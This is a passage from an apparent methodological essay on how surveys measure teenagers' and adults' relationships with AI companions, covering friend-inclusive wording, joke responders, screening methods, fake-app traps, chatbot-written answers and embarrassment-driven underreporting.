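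In Gallup's survey, 93% of respondents had a close friend in person and 33% used AI as a companion, so at least 26% of respondents, or roughly four in five companion users, must fall into both groups. Companion users reported more loneliness, but the researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. They also warn against comparing ratings of AI companions directly with ratings of human friends, because young people may expect different things from each.

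### "You or a friend"

In Laird and colleagues' survey, 19% of students said that they or a friend of theirs had used AI "to have a romantic relationship" during the 2024–25 school year. This share was higher among students who reported more uses of AI at school. The figures were 42% each for using AI as a friend or companion and for using it to escape from real life, for example by pretending to be in a fantasy world.

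This wording lets a student in Nadia's position report her own relationship without admitting that it is hers. But 19% is not the share of students who have had an AI romance, because one boy with an AI girlfriend and ten friends who know about the relationship can produce eleven "yes" answers.

A simple model shows how much smaller the share could be. Suppose that a share *p* of students have had such a relationship and that each student knows the habits of *k* friends. The chance that any one person has not had one is 1 − *p*. The chance that neither the student nor any of the *k* friends has is (1 − *p*)^(*k* + 1), because all *k* + 1 people have to be without one. Everybody else answers "yes", so

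1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k* + 1) = 0.19,

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.81^(1/(*k* + 1)). The same formula, with 0.58 in place of 0.81, works for the item on friends and companions.

| Friends whose habits each student knows | Share with an AI romance | Share using AI as a friend or companion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 4.8% |

In a school of 1,000 students where each student knows the habits of five friends, about 35 AI romances would be enough for 190 students to answer "yes".

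The model treats students as independent, so a user's friends are no more likely than anyone else to be users. But real friends copy each other, and if AI romance is concentrated in a few friendship groups, the same number of users will produce fewer "yes" answers across the school. The true share must then be higher than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where everyone in a group has an AI romance or no one does, *p* is 19% however many friends each student has.

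The formula also holds only if students know everything about their friends' habits, which is hard to believe about romance. If each student has five friends but learns of only half of their AI romances, *p* rises from 3.5% to about 5.9%. The true share would also be higher if the users were isolated, because a teenager with one friend can appear in only one other person's answer. Even without secrecy or isolation, a mix of students with two friends and students with twenty will produce fewer "yes" answers than the formula predicts from the average number of friends.

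Gossip and jokes, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Five classmates could sincerely report a boy who brags about an AI girlfriend he doesn't have. If 3% of the students with nothing to report tick the box anyway, *p* with five friends falls from 3.5% to about 3.0%. The true share is also lower if students count casual acquaintances, such as teammates, as friends, since that makes *k* larger.

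With the number of friends set at five, the model gives 8.7% for friendship, close to the 9% of teenagers who told Robb and Mann that they saw or used a companion as a friend. But it gives 3.5% for romance, less than half of their 8%. One likely reason is that Robb and Mann's item included flirtatious interactions, which cover far more than relationships. Another is that teenagers probably tell their friends less about an AI girlfriend than about an AI friend. The agreement on friendship doesn't prove that five is the right number. Nobody can turn the 19% into a prevalence without knowing whom the students had in mind. For the true share to be 19%, however, friends would have to either have the same habits or know nothing about each other's.

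### Asking about romance

None of the results so far shows how many people say that they themselves are in a romantic relationship with an AI. Robb and Mann listed romance as one way of using or viewing a companion, and Laird and colleagues asked about respondents' friends as well.

Figures for adults have a different problem. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), one American in five has tried an AI product designed to simulate a romantic partner. The similarity to CDT's 19% is a coincidence, because CDT's figure includes friends, while this one counts anybody who has tried a certain kind of product. It includes a man who opened an AI girlfriend app once out of curiosity, but not a woman who has been in love with ChatGPT for a year, if she reads the question carefully, because nobody designed ChatGPT to simulate a romantic partner. Comparing the adult figure with Robb and Mann's 8% also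 does not establish that romance with AI is more common among adults than among teenagers, because the adult figure measures contact with a product and the teenage figure measures what respondents say they use companions for.

Rainie and Husser came closer to asking about the relationship itself. They asked adults how they would describe their relationship with AI, whether they felt emotionally connected to at least one chatbot, and how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. They also asked whether respondents believed that AI "cares about my well-being".

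These questions went only to people who passed the screening. After weighting, 27% of the 4,031 adults passed, and 1,000 of those who passed completed the full survey. A result of 10% among these companion users is therefore 2.7% of all internet-using adults.

Daily chatbot users were also more likely to pass the screening than people who used chatbots a few times a month (66% compared with 35%). This may be because companionship brings people back every day. But someone who uses ChatGPT daily for work may also eventually ask it about a quarrel with her sister, which could be enough to qualify. Under this broad definition, companion use was about as common among 18- to 29-year-olds (36%) as among 30- to 49-year-olds (38%), and less common among people aged 65 and over (14%).

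### What people mean by "friend"

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the Elon University centre that Rainie directs, describes its companion users as people who have "built bonds of connection, confidence and trust" with AI. They answered questions including "Do you consider AI to be a friend?" and could then comment in their own words. The comments in the Center's *From the 2026 survey* show that this description fits some of them poorly. One person wrote that AI "means nothing to me". Others use it to polish emails, check their children's maths homework or get advice on woodworking. They had all passed a screening for social or emotional use, but whatever use qualified them has evidently not become a bond.

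Other people called AI their best friend, a confidante, or "my only real buddy that won't betray me", as a reader of the headline might expect. Many more comments fell between the two. They described AI as a teacher, a colleague, a therapist or a good acquaintance, and one respondent accepted the word "companion" but rejected "friend". A yes-or-no question forces these people to choose, and two respondents with much the same relationship may answer differently.

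The most useful comments are those in which a "no" would have been misleading. One respondent described AI as a technology product with no real thoughts or feelings, but also said that poor health had left them very isolated and that they relied on AI for their social needs. This combination of dependence and disbelief is close to Felix's position. Another respondent used AI to vent suicidal feelings but said they felt no relationship with it. A researcher who counted only friendships and romances would leave out this respondent, who may be the one most in need of help.

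Some comments are also relevant to whether people believe AI has a mind. One person asks Gemini whether it is doing well and offers to answer any questions it might have. Another calls ChatGPT "Bestie" and counts it as a friend, but adds that it is wise to stay on AI's good side. That sounds more like the kind of precaution Peters calls acceptance than a settled belief in a mind. Another commenter says they use AI a lot and conceal it from other people.

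Free text doesn't settle every case. The respondent who wrote that AI is "the Biblical 'Beast'" may have been joking or may have meant it. Another comment reads like a chatbot's from its first sentence, "I don't have personal feelings or relationships". The respondent may write like that, or may have pasted the question into a chatbot and copied the reply, but a ticked box would have given no reason to suspect this.

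Percentages calculated from these comments would be unreliable, because commenting was optional and people with strong views for or against AI may have been more willing to do it. The comments are useful for showing which distinctions the next questionnaire needs to make, and a short text box can do the same in a survey of teenagers.

### A better set of questions

A researcher could avoid the word "companion" altogether and ask teenagers about things they have done. The following questions separate trying a chatbot for conversation, playing with it, confiding in it and being attached to it:

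1. **Trying.** Have you ever talked with an AI chatbot just to talk, and not to get something done? When did you last do this? (*In the past week; in the past month; longer ago; never*)
2. **Playing.** In the past month, have you acted out a story or a character with a chatbot? If so, was there a romance in the story?
3. **Confiding.** In the past month, have you told a chatbot about something in your own life that was upsetting you? If so, have you also told a person about it?
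4. **Being attached.** Is there one particular chatbot or character that you keep going back to? If so, do you want to talk to it when something bad happens? If you could never talk to it again, how would you feel a week later? (*I'd have forgotten about it; I'd be annoyed; I'd miss it a little; I'd miss it badly; not sure*)
5. **Romance.** Leaving aside any story, do you think of a chatbot or character as your boyfriend, girlfriend or partner? (*Yes; no; not sure; prefer not to say*)
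6. If there is a chatbot or character you keep going back to, what did you last talk about?

Everyone should get the first five questions, so that each result is a percentage of all teenagers surveyed. A teenager may confide in a chatbot without ever having talked to it "just to talk", and a filter after the first question would exclude her from the rest. The researcher should also publish the totals separately, because combining play and confiding in one figure would recreate the problem with the 33%.

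The questions on attachment are about one particular chatbot because people can miss AI in general without being attached to a companion. Rainie and Husser asked companion users whether they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI, and a programmer who depends on it for work could agree with that. The phrase "a week later" is there because almost anyone is annoyed on the day a favourite app disappears.

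If the researcher also wants to know about friends, the survey needs a separate item: "How many close friends do you have, and how many of them have told you that they have an AI boyfriend or girlfriend?" This would supply the *k* missing from CDT's data and keep the respondent's own relationship out of the count, though the count would still include any friends who were joking.

Amir would say "yes" to playing and to a romance in the story, and would expect to be annoyed if he lost the chatbot. Felix would give the same answers about play, but would also say that he confides in his chatbot and would miss it badly. Leo talked to his chatbot in the past week but would forget it by the next. Maya would say that her chatbot is her girlfriend outside any story, while Felix might well choose "not sure". Jonah can tick any answer, but he then has to invent a conversation for the text box. The question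 order may also help Nadia. She would never tick "romantic relationship", but before she reaches the question on romance she may already have admitted that she keeps going back to one character and would miss it badly.

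## Finding joke answers and other false answers

A teenager who jokingly claims to have an AI girlfriend has to make up more if a survey asks what they last talked about, but some will do it. Most of what researchers know about such respondents comes from surveys unrelated to AI. In those surveys, small numbers of teenagers falsely claimed to be adopted, disabled or gay, and their answers distorted what researchers believed about teenagers who really were.

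### The adoptees who were not adopted

Add Health, a US study that has followed a large group of teenagers into adulthood, used both a questionnaire at school and interviews at home. In *Questionnaire and Interview Inconsistencies Exaggerated Differences Between Adopted and Nonadopted Adolescents*, Fan, Miller and colleagues (2002) reported that results from the two sources differed on how adopted teenagers compared with others. They found a group who had probably claimed to be adopted when they weren't, and who also gave extreme answers about delinquency. The team concluded that its own earlier comparison of adopted and non-adopted teenagers might have substantially overstated the differences.

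WLRN's *'Mischievous Responders' Confound Research On Teens* (2014) reports a study in which interviews with parents showed that 19% of the teenagers who claimed to be adopted were not. It also describes a survey in which 253 students said they used an artificial limb, and 99% of them were joking. Parents can settle questions like these because they know whether they adopted their child, but they are much less likely to know whether their child has an AI girlfriend.

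In *An Exploratory Study about Inaccuracy and Invalidity in Adolescent Self-Report Surveys*, Fan, Miller and colleagues (2006) separated "jokesters", who gave false answers on purpose, from "inaccurate responders", who were careless or confused. On some outcomes, jokesters distorted the results considerably more than inaccurate responders did. The researchers thought this might not seriously bias studies of large groups, but could be a serious problem for research on small ones, such as adopted, immigrant or disabled teenagers. Research on teenagers in love with a chatbot may have the same problem, since they are presumably a small group too.

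### Ten odd questions in Wisconsin

Joseph Robinson-Cimpian, an educational psychologist who now publishes as Joseph Cimpian, coined the term "mischievous responder" after a reviewer asked how he knew that the gay teenagers in one of his studies were really gay. He couldn't ask their parents, so he looked for signs of joking in their other answers. His method uses screener items, which are questions unrelated to the study's topic that have rare answers a joker might find funny. For example, very few teenagers are exceptionally tall or have two children, so a student who claims several such things at once is probably not telling the truth.

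The University of Illinois' *Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys* describes a test of the method on a 2012 web survey of more than 11,800 students at 22 Wisconsin high schools. More than 95% of students gave a rare answer to at most one of the ten screener items, and about 2% gave rare answers to three or more. Among students who said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning (LGBQ), 11.7% gave three or more rare answers, compared with 1.5% of heterosexual students.

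Removing everyone with three or more rare answers took out less than 2% of the sample but shrank the gap between LGBQ and heterosexual students in frequent suicidal thoughts by more than two-thirds. The share of transgender students who reported such thoughts fell from over 25% to under 1%.

That last fall is steep enough to raise doubts about the method as well as the data. Some of the students he removed may have been honest and in serious trouble. But the gap between LGBQ and heterosexual students at least shows how much a published finding can depend on a few dozen questionnaires.

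### Why rare answers suffer most

False claims distort figures for rare things most, and a simple formula shows how few jokers it takes. Suppose that a share *j* of respondents are jokers and that a share *q* of the jokers tick "yes" to a particular question. Everyone else answers truthfully, and a share *p* of them say "yes". The survey will then report

*r* = (1 − *j*)*p* + *jq*,

and a researcher who knew *j* and *q* could recover the true share among sincere respondents:

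*p* = (*r* − *jq*)/(1 − *j*).

The formula leaves out people like Nadia, who hide a relationship. If 3% of respondents are jokers and 60% of them tick "yes", jokers add 1.8 percentage points to the reported figure, or 18 people in a sample of 1,000, whether the question is about something common or rare.

| Reported share | True share among sincere respondents | Share of "yes" answers that are jokes |
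|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.7% | 4% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 9% |
| 8% | 6.4% | 23% |
| 4% | 2.3% | 45% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 90% |

Correcting for these rates would reduce Robb and Mann's figure for teenagers who said they used companions for romance or flirting from 8% to 6.4%. If a survey found that 2% of teenagers said they were married to a chatbot, almost all of those answers would be jokes.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the guesses for *j* and *q*. If all the jokers ticked the romance box, a reported 8% would mean a true figure of 5.2%, and if only a tenth did, the true figure would be 7.9%. The value of *q* also varies between questions. "I have an AI girlfriend" is a much better joke than "I asked a chatbot for advice", so jokers probably inflate the figures for romance more than those for emotional support.

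Jokers distort comparisons between groups even more. Suppose 80 of 1,000 teenagers report an AI romance, and 18 of them are jokers while 62 are sincere. Suppose also that 2% of sincere teenagers have been expelled from school, whether or not they have an AI romance, and that 60% of jokers claim to have been. About 12 of the 80, or 15%, will then report an expulsion, compared with just under 3% of the other 920, who include a few jokers. A researcher would conclude that teenagers with AI partners are five times as likely to have been expelled, although there is no difference among sincere teenagers. Something similar happened with the adoptees.

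### Removing one per cent at a time

Counting rare answers treats every screener item alike and needs a cutoff, such as three. Cimpian and colleagues (2018) used a more flexible procedure on the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, a large health survey that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs in high schools. They had data from 148,960 students and wanted to know how far jokers had inflated 20 differences between LGBQ and heterosexual students, from hopelessness to heroin use. The procedure works as follows:

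1. **Choose the screeners.** The researchers picked seven items that they thought had no connection with sexual orientation, including height, how often students ate carrots and when they had last been to the dentist.
2. **Predict the answer that jokers might fake.** A boosted regression uses the screener answers alone to predict whether each student reported being LGBQ. It builds its prediction from many small decision rules, fitting each new rule to the errors that the earlier ones left. It can therefore pick up combinations, such as great height together with a huge appetite for carrots, that a simple count would miss.
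3. **Rank the students.** If the screeners really have nothing to do with sexual orientation, they should predict it badly and everyone should get a similar score. Students with high scores are those whose odd answers tend to go with an LGBQ answer, and they are the most likely jokers.
4. **Remove the top 1% and recalculate.** The researchers estimate all 20 differences again without those students. Then they remove the next 1%, recalculate, and so on.
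5. **See which differences survive.** If a difference barely changes as suspects leave the sample, jokers probably didn't create it. If it collapses, it depended on a few students with strange answers.

Removing the respondents most likely to be joking reduced the differences by an average of 46% among boys and 23% among girls, according to Medical Xpress' *Mischievous responders taint LGBQ health estimates in national survey* (2018). These figures are best read as upper limits, because the paper's abstract, which Medical Brief reproduces, uses the words "up to". Differences in drug and alcohol use shrank most, and some disappeared. Differences in bullying and in having considered suicide hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a separate national sample of over 14,000 students, the average reductions were 64% for boys and 12% for girls.

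The result on suicide seems to contradict the one from Wisconsin, where most of the gap vanished. This may be because the Wisconsin figures were for *frequent* suicidal thoughts. Cimpian and his colleague Jennifer Timmer tested the theory that joke answers distort results most when a question offers an extreme option, in a preregistered replication called *2017 YRBS Mischievous Responders* (Cimpian, 2019). Someone answering as a joke will choose "40 or more times" over "once". If the theory is right, a survey on AI companions should get more false answers from an option like "I talk to my AI partner all day" than from a plain question about whether the respondent has ever confided in a chatbot.

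The replication also compared four ways of dealing with jokers. Using boosted regression to rank students by how suspicious their answers were, then removing the highest-ranked, could cut the differences among boys in half. Keeping everyone in the sample and statistically adjusting for suspicious answers had almost no effect. A researcher who tried only one method could therefore have concluded from the same data that jokers were a large problem or hardly a problem, depending on the method.

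Some researchers prefer to exclude respondents by fixed rules. *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence*, for example, excluded adolescents who claimed to be under 13 although they were in higher grades, gave an extreme height or body mass index, or said that their hearing, sight and mobility were all extremely poor. Readers can see exactly who such rules remove, but the rules miss jokers who give plausible answers to the questions being checked.

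### When honest teenagers look like jokers

The main objection to screening is that it may remove the people a study is about. Six critics, two of whom had worked with Cimpian on the 2018 study, point out in *A Response to Cimpian and Timmer (2020)* (Phillips, Felt and colleagues) that some of that study's screener items are related to sexual orientation. Other research has found that asthma, teenage pregnancy and carrying a gun to school are associated with belonging to a sexual minority. An honest lesbian student with asthma who carries a weapon because she is afraid of her classmates could get a high mischief score.

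Boosted regression makes this problem worse because it uses any link between the screeners and an LGBQ answer, whether jokers created the link or it exists in real life. Removing the students with the highest scores shrinks the differences in either case, so Phillips and colleagues argue that smaller differences don't prove that a screener works.

They also object that the cutoff is arbitrary. They say the 2018 study had to remove between 10% and 20% of its data before the differences changed significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the number of jokers other researchers have found. In *Are jokesters screwing up our data on gay teenagers?*, Russell and Fish (2017) searched Add Health for teenagers whose answers clashed with their parents' and for those who gave improbable combinations of ten rare answers, such as involvement in several stabbings or shootings. They classified fewer than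 2% as mischievous. Teenagers attracted to their own sex were no more likely to be in this group than other teenagers, and they still had poorer mental health after the researchers adjusted for mischief.

Part of the disagreement may come from where teenagers fill in the survey. Phillips and colleagues suggest that surveys at home, such as Add Health's interviews, may attract fewer false answers than surveys at school. At school, a boy may give joke answers to amuse friends sitting nearby.

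Cimpian's 2014 paper had already acknowledged that the method would flag some honest students and miss some jokers, according to the American Educational Research Association's news release *Study*. He argued that running no check at all could do more harm, including to the minorities concerned. The results on bullying are a better defence of the method. If the screeners had mainly removed honest LGBQ students with difficult lives, the difference in bullying should have shrunk as well, and it didn't. According to NYU Steinhardt's *Mischievous Responders*, Cimpian's view is that jokers inflate estimates of LGBQ students' drug and alcohol use but have virtually no effect on estimates of their higher risk of bullying and suicidal thoughts.

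This is good evidence that the method doesn't erase all such differences, but the method could still have removed some honest students who really did use drugs. The replications don't rule this out, because a screener that misclassifies the same kind of honest student as a joker will do so in every dataset.

Screening could easily remove sincere heavy companion users too. A researcher might use blindness, serious disability or having no friends as screener items, and remove the teenagers whose answers best predicted an AI romance. Some of them would be jokers, but others would be isolated or housebound teenagers who had turned to a chatbot for company, like the adult in the Elon survey whose poor health had left them dependent on AI for their social needs. In the CDT survey by Laird and colleagues, 50% of students with a special education or disability plan had conversations with AI at least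 once a week, compared with 30% of other students. Disability is therefore a poor screener for a study of companions, unless jokers produced that difference too.

Removing sincere respondents by mistake can distort an estimate as much as the jokers did. In the earlier example of 1,000 teenagers, 30 were joking and 62 had genuine AI romances, and the survey reported 8% when the truth was 6.4%. Suppose a screener catches 24 of the jokers but also flags 30% of the teenagers with genuine romances and 1% of everyone else. It removes 52 teenagers, more than half of them sincere. About 47 of the remaining 948 report a romance, so the estimate falls to 5%, almost as far below the truth as the original figure was above it.

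Questions about height and carrots are safer, but even these need testing. Before removing anyone, the researcher could check whether a sample of flagged respondents have a chat history. Phillips and colleagues recommend interviewing respondents about why they answered as they did, because a questionnaire can't show their motives. They prefer the term "inaccurate responders" because an impossible answer may come from a confusing question, poor reading or a typing error.

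### Careless and paid respondents

Unlike jokers, careless respondents aren't looking for the funniest answer, so their effect on the total depends on the question's format. If a question offers only "yes" and "no", someone clicking at random says "yes" half the time, so *q* is 50%. If a page offers ten kinds of relationship and he ticks one at random, *q* for romance is 10%. If he ticks nothing, *q* is zero and he makes the reported figure slightly too low.

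People taking paid surveys may also have a reason to say "yes" falsely, because many surveys begin by asking whether the respondent uses some product, and a person who says "no" may not get to continue. Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those who gave their age as under 30 said they were. When Pew asked a probability panel the Holocaust question from the *Economist* poll, only 3% of under-30s agreed that the Holocaust was a myth.

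Mercer tested ways of removing these bogus respondents from an opt-in sample of 11,114 US adults in November 2024. He used four trap questions, including the one about the International Space Station. When shown a list of social media platforms, 6% said they used Fizzypress, which doesn't exist, and 9% said they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920. Some respondents fell for more than one trap, and 18% fell for at least one.

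Mercer then counted how many people had said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 other questions, many of them about uncommon things. Before any cleaning, 7% of adults and 10% of those claiming to be under 30 had done so. After he removed everyone who had fallen for a trap, the share was 1% among adults and no more than 2% in any age group. This test is biased in the traps' favour, because both the traps and the other questions catch people who say "yes" too often. The improvement was smaller for written answers, where the share that were gibberish, irrelevant or otherwise problematic fell from 12% to 7%.

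He also tried matching respondents to voter records, which made matters worse. People who refused to give their name and address were more reliable than those who agreed. Only 3% of the refusers said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of the others. Teenagers under 18 can't vote, but the result is still relevant to surveys of them, because requiring names to keep out frauds would exclude girls like Nadia and might still let in many frauds.

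An earlier Pew comparison gives an idea of how much random recruitment helps. Eight percent of opt-in respondents said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 1% to 2% of respondents from probability panels.

### Answers written by machines

Respondents can now use chatbots to write their answers. In the 2024 Pew survey, Mercer judged that about 1% of the written answers were probably AI text. Their distinctive style made them easy to spot, but he notes that he may have missed subtler ones, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

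de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys*, found 49 suspicious answers in two surveys that had recruited people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The researchers first had a feeling of déjà vu. A participant in South Africa and another in the United States had described different programming problems in almost the same way, each with a short account of the problem, then of how ChatGPT had helped, then of what they had learned. One of the two surveys had included attention checks, and these had not kept such answers out.

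An automatic detector was of limited help. It rated 38 of the 49 answers as entirely machine-written and four as partly so, but scored the other seven 0%. The researchers thought the detector had missed some of these, because they closely resembled the rest. They may be right, but no one knows who wrote the answers, and a person who tells a story conventionally can sound like a machine.

In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), the same team compared the results of four surveys before and after removing suspicious responses. Percentages from multiple-choice questions mostly stayed the same, although some figures for particular groups changed. The conclusions the team drew from written answers changed more. The surveys covered software developers and computing students, so the share of suspicious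 answers may be quite different among 15-year-olds.

The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to use a text box to tell whether a respondent is joking. Jonah no longer has to invent a conversation with his AI girlfriend, because a chatbot can write one in seconds. Machine-written text is also weaker evidence of fraud in a survey about AI companions than in other surveys, because someone in a real relationship, like Felix, might ask his AI girlfriend to help him describe it.

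### Attention checks and an invented companion app

An attention check is a question with one correct answer that anyone who reads it can give. Phillips and colleagues suggest instructions such as "please mark B for this item", or a simple sum. One advantage of these checks is that they are unrelated to sexual orientation or love of chatbots. But Jonah is reading every word, so he will pass unless he decides to fail as a joke. A chatbot filling in the survey will also pass. Mercer reports that many attention checks miss most bogus respondents and confuse some genuine ones. Checks for people who finish too fast or choose the same option every time also miss most bogus respondents.

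Researchers therefore need several checks, because each kind of false answer leaves different traces:

| Respondent | What may give them away | What they will often pass |
|---|---|---|
| Joker | Several absurd claims at once | Attention checks |
| Careless | A failed attention check, contradictory answers | Questions where skipping counts as "no" |
| Paid to finish | "Yes" to products that don't exist | Speed checks |
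| Using a chatbot to answer | Stories that closely resemble other respondents' | Attention checks, sometimes AI detectors |

A survey about AI companions could look for false answers by including an app that doesn't exist. The researcher asks which apps the respondent has used to chat with an AI character and lists Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and an invented one, such as Brindlechat. Drug surveys have done the same with a made-up drug in a long list of real ones. The researcher should put the fake app in the middle of the list and make sure that no real app has the same name or a similar one, which is hard because new apps appear all the time.

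If 4% of teenagers say they have used Brindlechat, an invented app, their other answers need a closer look, and similar false claims have probably inflated the figures for the real apps too. One tick is not enough to exclude someone, since a teenager who has tried a dozen companion apps may honestly think that Brindlechat was one of them. Heavy users are more likely to make this mistake than people who have never opened a companion app. Adding a second invented app, or asking how often the respondent uses Brindlechat, would make an honest mistake less likely.

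Asking about an invented app won't identify someone like Ben, who answers truthfully until the question on romance. One way to find him is to ask at the end whether he told the truth. In one survey that WLRN describes, 12% of students admitted that they hadn't. Some of them may have altered only one embarrassing answer, so it would be better to ask which questions they answered falsely and why.

Researchers may also be able to prevent some joke answers. Jackson Terry, a 14-year-old from Ohio whom WLRN interviewed, had watched classmates answer a survey with jokes. He said he wanted to know who would see his answers, and advised researchers to explain what they were asking and why.

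Whatever checks they use, researchers should report the result with and without the suspicious respondents, as Cimpian and colleagues did. Suppose 8% of teenagers in a survey report an AI romance. If removing the most suspicious 5% of the sample lowered that share to 7%, readers could have some confidence in it. If the share fell to 4%, they would know that much of the finding depended on those few respondents.

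### CDT's rising figures

Such a check would be particularly useful for CDT's finding that students who reported more school uses of AI were also more likely to say that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI. Laird and colleagues divided students into three groups by how many of six school uses they reported. The share reporting such a relationship was 9% among students with no more than one use, 16% among those with two or three, and 32% among those with four or more. The figures for mental health support, companionship and escape from real life rose too, from about a quarter to about 60%. Laird and colleagues present this as a connection between schools' use of AI and risks to students.

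A habit of ticking "yes" would produce the same pattern. Suppose AI use at school is unrelated to AI romance, and 9% of sincere students in every group say "yes" to the romance question. Now add some students who say "yes" to most things. Most of them land in the top group because they report many school uses, and 80% of them also report a romance. If 109 of the 337 students in the top group are such students, 32% of that group will report a romance. If 35 of the 355 in the middle group are, 16% of that group will. Together, these 144 students would make up 14% of the sample, which is twice the share of Mercer's adults who said "yes" to ten or more questions but less than the share who fell for a trap. CDT's methodology mentions no check for joking or careless answers.

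The rise could equally be real. Students who use AI in class may become comfortable with it and start talking to it at home, and 31% of those who had personal conversations with AI said they did so on a device or program from their school. A third possibility is that some students notice more than others. The answers to both questions depend on what a student knows about other people, so a sociable, observant student could report both more school uses of AI and more friends with AI partners.

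Other results from the same survey are mixed on whether students were agreeing with every statement. Students who reported more school uses were more likely to say they would rather work with AI than with a teacher (25% in the lowest group, 52% in the highest), but they were also more likely to agree that AI exposes students to extreme views (23% and 51%). People who agree with both praise and criticism may be agreeing with everything. However, agreement that AI in class made students feel less connected to their teacher rose only from 46% to 56%, less than one would expect if a large share of the highest group agreed with whatever they read.

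The simple model also explains too little. With the same 109 students in the top group, it predicts about 43% for companionship and the other two personal uses, but the reported figures reached 60%. A weaker tendency to say "yes" among many more students could explain the gap, but so could real differences in how students use AI.

The results on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) are also inconclusive. The share of students who had heard of one depicting somebody at their school rose from 16% to 61% across the three groups. Among teachers, the share rose from 13% to 45% with the number of ways they used AI themselves. Teenage humour can't explain the teachers' answers, but a habit of saying "yes" could. People who use AI a lot are also more alert to news about it, which could explain the pattern too.

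The published percentages are not enough to choose between these explanations, because they show how each group answered each question but not how each student answered the whole set. CDT could use the individual responses to remove students who ticked nearly everything, including items unrelated to AI. If the rise from 9% to 16% to 32% remained, a general habit of saying "yes" would be a less likely cause. CDT could also check the answers about special education or disability plans, which schools keep records of. In the survey, 394 of the 1,030 students, or 38%, said they had such a plan. If the national share is much lower, and CDT did not recruit these students on purpose, some of the 394 were probably ticking "yes" out of habit.

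A new survey could do better by asking each school or its teachers how they use AI, and asking only the students about romance. A student who ticks "yes" to everything would still raise his school's figure for romance, but not its figure for AI use.

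## Estimating what respondents hide out of embarrassment

Removing joke answers usually lowers an estimate of AI romance, but it doesn't correct for respondents who have a bond with a chatbot and answer "no". Screener items can't identify these respondents, because their questionnaires look just like those of people who have never opened a companion app. Researchers can try to make it easier for them to tell the truth. They can also use indirect methods, which estimate how many people are hiding something without identifying them.

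### Stigma and secrecy

People with AI partners often keep quiet about them. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in such relationships, said the worst part was that "you can't tell anyone". Another watched videos mocking people who turn to AI for emotional support, read the comments, and began to wonder whether the relationship was okay. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), one participant told family members, including adult children, that the AI was for business.

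Surveys suggest respondents have reason to be careful about what they admit. Talker Research (2026) found that 24% of Americans count flirting with an AI as cheating, and that 36% of Generation Z would consider a partner's AI romance a dealbreaker. In YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*, 78% of US adults said they definitely could not have a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and 1% said they had formed a deep emotional bond with one. In Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), 92% were unlikely to consider it.

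The last two surveys are weaker evidence of stigma than they look. A man can rule out an AI girlfriend for himself without thinking less of anyone who has one. He may also have considered it but be too embarrassed to say so, in which case embarrassment distorts the answers that are meant to help measure it. Opinion is also mixed. Almost half of the young adults in a survey of six large economies thought AI romantic companionship would make people happier over the next decade, compared with a quarter of people aged 55 and over, according to Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026).

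People who hide a relationship from their family may still disclose it in a survey. The participant with the business story, for example, told the researchers the truth. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 chatbot users described in a questionnaire occasions when they had concealed their use of AI from somebody. In Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, 15% of the dating, engaged and married young adults reported regularly using chatbots that simulate a committed partner, although their human partners may not know.

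Studies like these can't include people who wouldn't tell a researcher about their relationship with an AI. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which followed 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion, acknowledges that stigma may have affected both what participants shared and who took part. A few people refuse in writing. One companion user answered, "Like I want to put it here for somebody to read", when Rainie and Husser asked what users tell AI but not other people.

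### Reasons to exaggerate

Social desirability bias can also raise the figures, because different audiences approve of different answers. A boy whose friends all boast about their AI girlfriends may claim to have one too. Unlike Jonah, he wants people to believe him. Politeness could have a similar effect in interviews. Someone who has agreed to talk for an hour about her bond with a chatbot may not like to admit that she finds the chatbot a bit dull.

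Some respondents may exaggerate their relationship with AI to seem modern. The economist Alex Imas points out in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that workers whose employers encourage AI may claim to use it more than they do. Similarly, an enthusiast for new technology might describe ChatGPT as a friend. The same person might also answer differently in different settings, as when a teenager boasts about an AI girlfriend at school but denies having one at home. Researchers therefore can't assume that every embarrassing subject produces an underestimate.

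### Who might see the answer

People generally admit to more embarrassing behaviour on a form they fill in themselves than to an interviewer. With a form, Nadia doesn't have to watch a stranger's face as she answers or feel pressure to be polite. But a form also makes joking easier, because Jonah doesn't have to keep a straight face. A parent in the room probably discourages both embarrassing admissions and jokes, so a survey at home may contain fewer false claims but more false denials than one at school.

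Collecting names gives Nadia another reason to tick "no". Anonymity should help her answer honestly if she believes in it. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People*, a 2022 study of hidden attitudes, notes that a private, anonymous survey already removes some of the pressure to misreport, so misreporting may be more common in other surveys.

The teenagers in Pew's survey answered online, without an interviewer, but McClain and colleagues reached them through their parents, who also answered questions about chatbots. Among the parents, 58% said they would not be OK with their child getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 45% said the same of casual conversation. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for comfort might reasonably worry that a parent would see their answers.

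The teenagers did not hide chatbot use in general, since they reported more of it than their parents did. But most teenagers who use chatbots have used them for schoolwork, which is easier to admit than a romance with one.

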